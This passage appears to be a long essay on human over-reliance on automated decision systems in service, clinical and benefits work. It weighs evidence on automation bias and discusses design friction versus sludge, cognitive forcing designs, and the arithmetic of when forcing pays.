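# Design friction, contestability and human review as remedies for over-compliance with automated systems

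## How automated systems lead people to comply and hurry

Banks, insurers, benefits offices, clinics and help lines use automated systems to sort cases, draft letters and recommend decisions. Over-compliance is people's readiness to accept a system's output when its accuracy does not warrant it. Three remedies aim to reduce it. Design friction is a step, delay or demand for effort that designers add so that a person thinks before acting. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to challenge an output and get it corrected. In human review, someone with the power to change an output examines it before it takes effect or after a challenge. All three are meant to interrupt a process in which acceptance leads to more acceptance, and their success depends on how that process works.

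Over-compliance involves both the employee who works with a system's outputs and the customer or claimant who receives them. Two scenarios from the experiments in *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) show the position of each. In one, a representative at an electronics shop is processing a refund. The customer has reported a missing charger, but the AI-generated refund report omits it. The representative can send the report to the finance department or reject it. In the other, a diagnostic report on a television suggests a defect in its internal power unit, which the warranty would cover, but the AI-generated decision letter blames the electricity supply in the customer's home. The experiment covers only the employee's decision. If the letter were sent, the customer would have a finished explanation from the company, would probably never have seen the diagnostic report, and could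 either pay for a new television or start a dispute of unknown length.

### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system fails to flag, without checking other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that researchers described the bias first in aviation and later in clinical decision support. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as an employee would by posting the letter about the television. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as with the forgotten charger. Errors of omission are probably harder to notice, since the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

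Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. An employee who never checks the system's outputs shows automation bias in every case, but overreliance only when the system is wrong. If the system is right 95 times in 100, the habit usually does no harm and saves a lot of time.

### The feedback loop

The argument that over-compliance feeds itself has four links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

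Accepting an automated system's output is faster than checking it, because to check it an employee has to open the original file, compare the two and sometimes work the case out again. Customer service agents in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, took on average between 6 and 8 seconds over an AI suggestion, which leaves little time for opening a file.

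The faster pace then becomes the target. When average handling time falls, managers tend to plan staffing and set the next goal from the new average. Laboratory experiments on automation bias cannot test this claim about management because they do not include managers.

When people have to meet a tighter time target, they spend less time checking an automated system's output, because they can't do much to shorten the act of accepting it.

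Finally, organisations record unchallenged outputs as correct, because they have no evidence of a mistake when the employee does not check and the customer does not complain. They can then start to treat acceptance as a measure of how well the system performs. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), which describes a system for recommending money transfers, lists the share of transferred money that followed accepted recommendations as one of its deployment measures. The paper warns that a high share is not the same as financial benefit, but a busy manager could easily read it that way. If developers train the next version of a system on such records, it learns from past errors as if they were correct.

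An invented example shows how the links combine. Suppose that accepting an output takes 2 minutes and checking one takes 10. Suppose also that 10% of outputs are wrong and that checking a wrong output always reveals the error. If staff check a share *c* of their cases, the average time per case is 2(1 − *c*) + 10*c*, or 2 + 8*c* minutes. They begin by checking half, which gives an average of 6 minutes. Management then cuts the target time per case by 10% three times, and staff meet each target by checking less.

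| | Average minutes per case | Share checked | Errors let through (% of cases) | Errors caught (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After one cut | 5.4 | 0.43 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| After two cuts | 4.9 | 0.36 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| After three cuts | 4.4 | 0.30 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The system's error rate has not changed, but the errors that reach customers have risen from 5% to about 7% of cases. Management sees only the last column, the override rate, which is the share of outputs that staff change. It has dropped from 5% to 3%, which makes the system look two-fifths more accurate. Ten such cuts in time would leave almost no checking, and an eleventh would give staff less time than they need just to accept an output.

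The example assumes that staff pick the cases to check at random. Experienced employees presumably check the ones that look odd, so errors would rise more slowly than in the example. The example also assumes that a check always works, which understates errors, because a reviewer who glances at an output and approves it takes time but provides no protection.

### Deference in single decisions

The best-supported part of the argument is that people defer to machines on individual decisions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose items invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.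 Most participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident rationale, on others.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. The gain was 25 points, and the abstract reports the loss as 15. People with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Access also raised confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

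Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", but they concede that deferring can be sensible, and their results support this. With right and wrong answers in equal shares, the two accuracy figures average about 51%, which is better than people managed alone. If behaviour stayed the same, an assistant that was right only 37% of the time would still leave the group slightly ahead. Average accuracy is therefore not an argument against deference, at least in tasks that people do badly unaided. The argument has to rest on the cases where the machine is wrong and someone who would have got the answer right no longer does, which in a benefits office means a mistake in a particular person's claim.

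The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on the machine is mixed. In the second experiment, participants given 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chat about as often as the others (50% of puzzles against 54%) and followed faulty advice at nearly the same rate (72% against 75%). Their accuracy was lower with or without the chatbot. It fell from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the chatbot, and among regular users of the chatbot it fell from 80% to 71% when the advice was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. But in an analysis that pooled the three experiments, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people who had consulted a faulty chatbot would adopt its answer rather than correct it, although the confidence interval runs from just above 1 to almost 10. Few people under time pressure both rejected the wrong answer and found the right one.

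Bonuses and immediate feedback helped more. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. This group overrode faulty advice 42% of the time, against 20% in the control group. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often than the controls, so they had not become suspicious of all advice. Even so, they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without it. The experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, so their effects can't be separated. If the feedback made the difference, that is a problem for service organisations, because the representative with the refund report hears about the charger only if the customer complains again, and until then the record shows a case handled correctly.

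A 2023 experiment suggests that professional training only partly protects people from following wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

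Sánchez warns against applying these numbers to clinical practice. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions, no patient's care depended on the readings, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment still shows that expertise reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it.

It also mostly concerns errors of commission. For omission, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included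 many AI errors. But people seem to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that they need not look there.

Some studies find that experts do not defer to automated systems, and deference varies a good deal with the person, the task and the way the advice is given. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63% with or without the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms overturned a wrong first opinion more readily when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, cites one trial in which judges followed 70% of recommendations and several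 studies in which people often overrode the algorithm.

Le and Kunz attribute complacency in service work to a lack of accountability. They define complacency as knowingly neglecting to check an AI's output, and distinguish it from overreliance, the belief that the system knows better. In one of their six experiments, which had 1,370 participants in total, 160 retail workers received customer reviews and an AI-generated summary of them. The summary included a claim that customers liked the colour options, which no review had mentioned. Le and Kunz told some participants that they would have to verify the output thoroughly and justify their decision to a manager, and told others that a basic check would do. Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and each extra point on the complacency scale multiplied the odds of accepting the false summary by about 1.7. Years in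 retail made no difference to complacency.

The refund scenario is the most relevant to hurry. The researchers varied how complicated the refund procedure was and how many other urgent tasks were waiting. Low accountability was associated with complacency when the procedure was complex and the workload was heavy. In the other three combinations, the association was too weak to distinguish from zero.

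These were role-plays, so a wrong refund hurt nobody. The statistical models also use how accountable participants *felt* rather than which instruction they received, so a generally conscientious person could score high on accountability and low on complacency whatever the instruction. In the retail sample, felt accountability explained about 6% of the variation in complacency. Still, if the distinction between complacency and overreliance holds up, it matters for remedies, because reminding staff that the AI makes mistakes will do little for an employee who already knows that and is busy with other cases.

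In field data from Alibaba, service agents followed 22.8% of the AI's suggestions when these matched the customer's identified problem and 19.1% when they did not. It would be hard to call these agents over-compliant, since they did not follow about four in five suggestions. But they were barely more likely to follow a suggestion that matched the problem than one that did not, so their low acceptance rate doesn't show that they checked suggestions carefully.

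### Whether the loop strengthens over time

All of this concerns a single decision or sitting. The idea of a feedback loop, in which acceptance today leads to more acceptance next month, is a stronger claim, and there is much less evidence for it.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the closest experimental test. Fifty people judged whether the average expression in arrays of 12 faces was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the arrays were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition algorithm trained on their answers classified arrays as sad 65% of the time, because it learned the slight bias in the noisy data and amplified it. On every trial, a new group then gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's, and could change theirs. When the algorithm's answer differed from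 theirs, they switched about a third of the time.

On each trial, participants committed to an answer before seeing the algorithm's, and these initial answers drifted over time. Participants judged 50.7% of the arrays to be sad in the first block of trials with the algorithm, and 61.4% in the last. Copying cannot explain this increase, since they had not yet seen the algorithm's answer for that trial. Another group did the same task with answers from other people instead of the algorithm, and showed no such drift.

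The same mechanism can also improve people's judgements. In a second task, participants estimated the direction of moving dots. They became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm and more biased when they worked with a biased one. In a follow-up, accuracy kept improving over five blocks with the accurate algorithm. Participants reported that the biased algorithm influenced them less than the accurate one, although both had shifted their judgements equally. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on people noticing when a machine has swayed them.

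Glickman and Sharot's experiments therefore support one part of the loop, that repeated exposure to a system's errors can change how people judge unaided. They do not show that people check less over time, and participants had no handling-time target and nothing to gain by skipping a check. In the face task, an algorithm trained on one group's answers influenced a second group, but it was not retrained on the second group's answers.

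Elsewhere, repetition has reduced reliance. Participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) set prices in a laboratory market and could use an algorithm to do it. Most did at first, but use declined over successive rounds, particularly when the algorithm took over the decision entirely. In theory, repetition could either increase or reduce reliance. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who starts to respond consistently to recommendations once they arrive often enough, and discusses decision-makers who stop responding when there are too many, as people do with alarms that are mostly false.

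The best candidate for evidence of an effect over months in real work is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, reported by Sánchez. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists before and after their centres introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's prompts, but a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could also produce this drop. Sánchez classes the result as an early signal.

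Long-run data on service employees are even scarcer. Le, Sajtos and Kunz point out in *More than a collaborator* that research on people and machines in service has mostly looked at a single point in time. They expect both employees and the system to improve through repeated work together when employees correct the system and it learns from the corrections. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance immediately after exposure. Even *Better Together?* (2025), a multi-year field trial of a child protection algorithm, leaves the longer-run effects on workers' competence to future research.

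Some organisations hold records that run for months, but acceptance figures alone reveal little about why staff accept recommendations. In the money-transfer system, the share of money moved on accepted recommendations rose from 24% under the earlier workflow to an average of 74% over the first five and a half months of the new one. That rise could come from staff no longer checking the recommendations or from a better algorithm. Telling the two apart would take an independent check of the recommendations that staff accepted.

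## What design friction is and how it differs from obstruction

Design friction acts on the first link in the feedback loop, the time people save by accepting an output unchecked. For example, designers might keep the "approve" button inactive until a claims handler has opened the original file. But added steps and effort can also make a service miserable to use, and the amount of extra work may not distinguish a safeguard from an obstacle.

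### Where the idea came from

Usability practitioners long treated friction as a fault. Padigar (2024), in *Good and bad frictions in customer experience*, traces the word's entry into customer service design to 1995, when Bill Gates promised "friction-free capitalism" in his bestseller *The Road Ahead*.

Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, argued that some small obstacles are worth adding. They define a "microboundary" as a small obstacle just before an interaction that takes a little time and stops people rushing from one context into another. They compare it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but has time to reconsider while the ice melts. A microboundary is supposed to prompt a switch from fast, automatic thought (System 1) to slow, deliberate thought (System 2). In one of their examples, office workers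 installed a second mail app so that they wouldn't drift into work email on a Saturday night. Their best evidence for using friction in services is an experiment by Soboczenski and colleagues, in which people copied numbers more accurately when the type was harder to read, without being measurably slower.

Five years later, Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021) still found no clear definition of friction in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, and noted that nobody had settled whether a friction has to work to count as one. It is better to define friction by its purpose and judge its success separately. If a friction had to work to count as one, failed frictions would be excluded by definition and could not be evidence against the idea.

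Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, applied the idea to law. They model it on the speed bump, which makes drivers consider a risk they would otherwise ignore. They point to the online "I agree" button, which people press without reading the contract. One remedy they discuss is to show customers the most important terms and then test whether they have understood them. Companies mostly profit from fast clicks, so Frischmann and Benesch want the state to require friction, either directly or by demanding results that friction is the best way to achieve. The main obstacle in the United States is the constitutional protection of speech. They reply that such rules resemble a ban on megaphones at night, which courts review more leniently as long as the ban doesn't depend on what people are saying.

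Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, sort useful friction along two axes. One runs from holding action back to stimulating it, and the other from pursuing a goal the person already has to opening up new possibilities. Together they give four types. In the table, the slow checkout lane is Chen and Schmidt's example, and the other three examples are invented.

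| | Serves an existing goal | Opens up other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Holds action back | *Self-control:* a betting site waits a day before raising a customer's deposit limit | *Questioning assumptions:* a benefits system shows a caseworker the evidence against its recommendation |
| Stimulates action | *Prompting movement:* an insurer has a customer commit to a date for sending missing documents | *Deprioritising efficiency:* a supermarket runs a slow checkout lane for customers who want to chat |

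Questioning assumptions is the type of friction most relevant to over-compliance, because it targets behaviour people carry out without thinking. The slow lane is friction only in a loose sense, because it doesn't make anyone think before acting. Chen and Schmidt illustrate their model with cases but don't test it. Some of the cases are failures, such as Tesla drivers getting around a requirement to keep their hands on the steering wheel by attaching weights, or even oranges, to it.

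### Poor usability, nudges and sludge

Potholes and speed bumps both slow traffic, but nobody plans a pothole, and Frischmann and Benesch treat it as a sign of neglect. Poor usability in a service, such as a form that times out or a button that people can't find, is like a pothole. Planned friction isn't always useful either. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried random capital letters and shaking text while developing chatbot interfaces for an experiment, but dropped both because the answers became too hard to read.

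A nudge steers people towards one option and leaves the others open. Many nudges remove effort, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension automatically and lets them opt out. Automatic enrolment works because people don't stop to think, whereas design friction is meant to make them think and need not favour any outcome. A speed bump is both a nudge and friction, but a police sobriety checkpoint, which Frischmann and Benesch also count as friction, is not a nudge because drivers have to stop.

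Sludge is the hardest to separate from design friction, since it consists of the same steps and delays. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions", such as paperwork that costs people time or money and may deprive them of services. Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, puts the paperwork that the US government imposed in 2015 at 9.78 billion hours, and would class much of it as sludge. *Sludge and transaction costs* points out that friction that protects security or helps with self-control is not sludge under Sunstein's definition. But almost any organisation can offer a justification for its own forms, so the definition needs a standard for what counts as "unjustified".

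### A test with three questions

Three questions supply most of that content:

- Whose interest does the step serve?
- Does the effort go into the decision or into the interface?
- Can the person still do what they came to do?

Design friction should benefit the person it slows down or someone affected by that person's decision, such as the claimant whose file an employee is handling. The typology in *Rethinking online friction in the information society* (Tomalin, 2023) includes a contrast between protective and commercial friction. Many steps are both, and a step that protects the customer isn't disqualified because it also benefits the organisation. It is more useful to look at who gains from a step than at what its designers intended. Sunstein told MediaPost that companies often introduce burdens that are harder to get through than the companies believe.

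Chen and Gero's experiment illustrates the difference between effort that helps users think and effort that distracts them. They had 24 people write short texts alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that had added friction. One of the six replied only with questions about the user's argument. Another showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time. Both raised workload, but the questions gave some participants ideas for their argument, while the disappearing answers left one participant preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". People who had used the questioning chatbot later scored 0.78 out of 1 for recalling their own text, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary one. Whether the effort helps also depends on the user. One participant who already knew what to argue and only wanted supporting facts found the questions frustrating.

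Frischmann and Benesch credit the legal scholar Mark Lemley with distinguishing friction meant to prohibit something from friction that only delays it so that people reflect. Design friction in a service should normally only delay the customer, but a delay that lasts past the customer's deadline amounts to a refusal.

A step that blocks people from something they are entitled to is obstruction, even if its purpose is good. A step they can get through is sludge if it serves only the organisation and their effort goes into operating the interface. If only one of those two conditions holds, the step usually needs a redesign.

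### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank holds a large transfer to a new payee. The hold gives a customer under pressure from a fraudster time to call a relative, and it may save the bank money if it would otherwise have to refund the loss. A screen asking whether anyone has told the customer to keep the payment secret gives them something to decide, which a bare countdown does not. The customer can still pay once the hold ends. But for someone who must pay for a house that afternoon, a hold until tomorrow amounts to a refusal, so the bank needs a quicker check for such cases if the hold is to count as friction rather than obstruction.

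A company might show three confirmation screens before a customer can cancel a subscription. One screen might help the customer, for example by warning that the company will delete their stored photographs. The other two add clicks but no new information, and benefit only the company. The customer can still cancel, so the extra screens are sludge rather than a blockade. If signing up took one click, comparing it with cancelling makes the sludge obvious. Frischmann and Benesch describe the same asymmetry in the iPhone's general location setting, where one touch turns tracking on, but turning it off brings up a warning and a second step in red.

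A phone menu that hides the route to an agent fails on all three counts, so it is obstruction whatever the law requires about reaching a person. It saves the company money, callers spend their effort on the menu, and some never get through. Hiding the option favours callers with patience and spare time, which have little to do with need, so a manager could not justify it as a way of rationing agents' scarce time to those who need it most. Sunstein lists rationing among the legitimate uses of sludge, but finds that such defences are usually more attractive in principle than in practice.

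The last case is a box in which employees must give a reason whenever they reject a machine's suggestion. It seems to pass, since the claimant benefits from a considered decision, the employee's effort goes into explaining that decision, and rejection remains possible. It also gives developers a record of where the system goes wrong. But the box makes compliance easier than dissent, because an employee who accepts the suggestion writes nothing. Le and Kunz found more complacency among people who felt less accountable, and this design holds staff to account only for disagreeing. The reasons may also be of little use. Ma, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation*, note that people learn to satisfy password rules with superficial edits, and busy staff could likewise fill the box with superficial reasons.

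Where friction is placed therefore matters as much as how much there is. Suppose staff handle 100 cases and reject 5 suggestions, and each reason takes 2 minutes to write. Filling in the box for every rejection adds 10 minutes of work, and accepting a suggestion adds none. If the employer instead asked for a reason in 5 cases picked at random, whatever the employee decided, the total would still be 10 minutes, but rejecting a suggestion would take no longer than accepting it. Someone who applies the three questions to only one step will miss this difference, so the questions have to cover the opposite choice as well.

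### The argument for friction and the objections to it

The argument that friction reduces over-compliance has four premises:

1. People often accept a system's output automatically.
2. A pause makes them deliberate.
3. Deliberation catches errors that they would otherwise let through.
4. The errors caught are worth more than the friction costs.

Not everyone who uses a service accepts automatically. Some people accept on purpose, as complacent employees do in Le and Kunz's sense, and Frischmann and Benesch themselves call it rational to click "I agree" unread. Interrupting such people gives them no new information, but friction can also work by making an action more burdensome. Drivers slow down for a speed bump because they expect a jolt, however alert they already are. If an employee has to open the file before approving, reading it takes less extra time than before. The burden has to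 fall on acceptance, however, and the reason box went wrong by placing it elsewhere.

The claim that a pause brings deliberation is the weakest of the four. After false rumours on WhatsApp led to lynchings in India, the company limited how widely users could forward messages that had already spread far, and reported a 70% drop in the spread of such messages. Some users may have thought harder about what they were forwarding, but others may just not have bothered with the extra taps. Gould and colleagues report that people barely notice a lockout (a short period in which users cannot proceed) if it is too brief, and turn to other tasks if it is too long. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a similar pattern for coloured highlights in AI-generated text, where too little friction left readers skimming and too much burdened them. Some people also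 evade the friction, as one participant did by padding requests with repeated letters when one of Chen and Gero's chatbots required prompts of at least 20 words.

Defenders of friction reply that designers should tie the pause to the content of the decision, so that thinking about the case is the easiest way past it. Experiments on cognitive forcing test this, for example by having people answer before they see the machine's advice. Knowing what a step is for also seems to help. *Security Authentication as Protective Friction* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which users preferred an app with added friction, and were more satisfied when they clearly understood the goal of the task. Pan and colleagues plan to test the idea on a Chinese government credit platform but have no results yet.

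Even real deliberation may not catch the error. The customer whose letter blames the electricity supply for a broken television can reread it repeatedly without learning that the diagnostic report blamed the power unit. People may also lack the ability to find the right answer. Shaw and Nave's participants solved fewer than half of their puzzles without a chatbot. The best remedy is to show people evidence during the pause, for example by putting the diagnostic report next to the draft letter. The number-copying experiment supports this premise for slips, where the correct answer is in plain view and people only have to look. Chen and Gero's study doesn't show whether it holds for harder judgements, because it measured workload, memory and people's sense of ownership of their text, not whether they caught a chatbot's mistakes.

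Whether friction catches enough errors to justify the time it takes depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a 30-second pause on every case leads staff to catch one in ten wrong outputs that they would otherwise have missed. If 10% of outputs are wrong, pausing on 100 cases takes 50 minutes and catches one extra error. If 1% are wrong, catching one extra error takes 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. That time could still be well spent if the error would have stopped someone's benefits, but hardly if it would have misspelled a street name. Friction can even use up all the time that the machine saves. In Chen and Gero's study, people took longer on average with each of the six modified chatbots than when they wrote alone.

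The usual reply is to apply friction selectively. Frischmann says in Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* that nobody argues for speed bumps every five yards. An organisation can reserve the pause for large sums, unusual cases or decisions that are hard to reverse. But it must then know in advance which cases are risky, and if the system that produces the outputs also picks the risky ones, the selection will have the same blind spots as the outputs.

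Average results can also hide that friction burdens some people more than others. Frischmann and Benesch note that the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots can completely shut out users with visual or cognitive disabilities, and that a speed bump delays an ambulance like any other vehicle. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots showed its answer only while the user held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard, which a person with the use of one hand could hardly manage. La Rosa and Beretta warn in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that making people think before they consult the machine may be useless or even harmful when time is critical, as it can be in a clinic. Designers can partly address these problems by offering an equivalent route for people who can't complete the step and a fast one for emergencies. Both routes have to be easy to find, and requiring disabled customers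 to prove their disability before using theirs would itself be sludge.

The objection that friction is paternalistic would hold even if its benefits outweighed its costs. Someone else has decided that an adult should think for longer, and imposes the delay even on people who have already thought. Chen and Schmidt concede that "hard" friction, which designers build into the technology itself, is often paternalistic. Defenders of friction reply that a delay leaves the choice open, and that a one-click design also steers people, usually towards what the company wants. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks frictionless design is neutral, but it doesn't show that a given customer needs protecting. For customers, the better answer is to let them set the friction themselves, as Cox and colleagues' office workers did with their mail apps. A bank could let customers switch off the transfer pause,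 but delay the change by a day so that a fraudster on the phone can't persuade them to remove the pause on the spot.

The objection is much weaker when the friction applies to employees. An employer who makes a caseworker look at the file before approving a refusal of benefits is protecting the claimant, rather than saving the caseworker from a bad choice. The claimant has no say in how carefully the caseworker reads.

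## Making people think before they see or accept a machine's advice

Cognitive forcing adds friction at the moment of decision so that people reason about a case before they take a machine's advice. Before designers applied it to AI, doctors used it through checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it because adding explanations to a system's advice had not stopped people from following bad advice. They suspected that people rarely work through each explanation and instead form a general view of the system, which looks more competent simply because it gives explanations.

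### Four ways to hold back the advice

The representative whose AI-generated refund report omits the missing charger could encounter that report in several ways.

In a decide-first design, the representative reads the customer's message and records what is missing before seeing the AI's report, and can then revise the list. The report can't anchor that first judgement, and any difference between the two lists, such as the charger, stands out. But a hurried employee can enter anything to bring up the report, and nothing makes them look into a disagreement once it appears.

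An on-request design hides the machine's advice until the user clicks a button. People sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, and they may read it with more interest if they have chosen to see it. Buçinca and colleagues considered this design a light form of forcing, presumably because clicking the button can become automatic.

A waiting design shows the report after a fixed delay, in the hope that the representative will form a guess in the meantime and use the report to test it. But the representative could spend the delay on something else, such as answering email.

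The last option is to give only part of the answer. The system might list the items that the customer's message mentions without drafting a report, or make a recommendation and leave out some of the reasoning. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) credits this approach with making people consider options and trade-offs themselves, but notes that the explanatory information still concerns only the option the machine favours. If the system recommends sending a report without the charger, its reasons won't much help someone who should be considering the charger.

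Of these designs, only deciding first routinely records what the employee thought without the machine. This could matter for the feedback loop, because an organisation could compare those first answers with the system's outputs instead of treating every unchallenged output as correct. But the first answers can still become biased. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the algorithm's response, and their initial answers still drifted towards its bias.

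### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute of similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

The researchers simulated the AI and controlled its mistakes. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs. The AI identified the right ingredient on nine of the 12 (75%). On the other three, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-highest carbohydrate content.

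Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestions immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. One version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants received the same suggestions and explanations only after making their own decision, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

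| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think before they saw or accepted its advice more than tripled the share of right answers, from about 8% with ordinary explanations to about 27%. That was still well below the 49% who found the right ingredient with no AI.

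Overall accuracy barely changed, so Buçinca and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that forcing would improve performance overall. Both groups also did worse than the AI would have done alone.

The test favoured forcing in one respect, because every meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, so a participant who looked at the photograph had a good chance of spotting the mistake. Results were weaker on the whole task, which also required participants to choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got both parts right 3% of the time with ordinary explanations, 9% with forcing and 18% with no AI. On this stricter measure, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

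Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forms of forcing, but the group using each was small enough that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

### When forcing pays

If forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong, it must have cost something when the AI was right, or overall accuracy would have risen more. The size of that cost follows from the averages. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if *x* is accuracy on the other three quarters, ordinary explanations give

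0.25 × 8 + 0.75*x* = 56, so *x* = 72.

The same sum for forcing gives

0.25 × 27 + 0.75*x* = 57, so *x* = 67.

Forcing therefore gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. The 5-point loss is inferred from the averages; Buçinca and colleagues did not report it. It is consistent with how Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues read the experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which was that forcing also made people rely less on correct predictions. People who think independently will sometimes reject a right answer.

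If an AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, forcing people to think first changes their accuracy by a net 19*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points. This improves accuracy if the AI errs in more than 5/24 of cases, or about 21%, and reduces it if the AI errs less often.

The next table applies the same figures to 1,000 cases. Its last column shows how much worse missing a machine error must be than turning a right answer into a wrong one to justify forcing.

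| AI is wrong in | Extra machine errors corrected | Right answers lost | Machine error must be worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of cases | 48 | 38 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 19 | 45 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 10 | 48 | 5 |
| 1% | 2 | 50 | 26 |

These numbers are illustrative. The uncertainty in the averages easily allows the true difference in overall accuracy to be two points higher or lower than measured, which would move the break-even point to about 11% or 29%. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way whatever the AI's error rate. In practice they would probably trust a better system more, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. Staff who know their work well might lose fewer right answers than study participants estimating carbohydrates. The calculation also leaves out the time that forcing takes.

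As a system improves, making people think before they see or accept its advice in every case corrects fewer errors and spoils more right answers. The argument for doing so therefore comes to depend on the errors being serious.

Higher stakes strengthen the case for making people think before they see or accept a machine's advice only when the machine's errors are worse than the ones people introduce. In a benefits office, a machine error might stop a valid claim, but so might an employee who wrongly rejects good advice. If both mistakes do equal harm, raising the stakes increases the gains and losses in the same proportion, so the break-even point doesn't change. The machine's errors could be worse, for example, if the system makes the same mistake in thousands of similar claims, while employees' mistakes are scattered. They could also be worse if a wrong refusal goes out immediately, while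 an employee's disagreement triggers a second look.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose a bank's system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the bank can pick out 100 cases that contain 20 of those errors. Forcing in all 1,000 cases would clearly reduce accuracy. In the selected cases, where the error rate is 20%, it would correct about as many errors as it introduced. The bank would benefit only if it could select cases more accurately, or if the errors that forcing corrected did more harm than the ones it introduced.

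### Making the check cheaper

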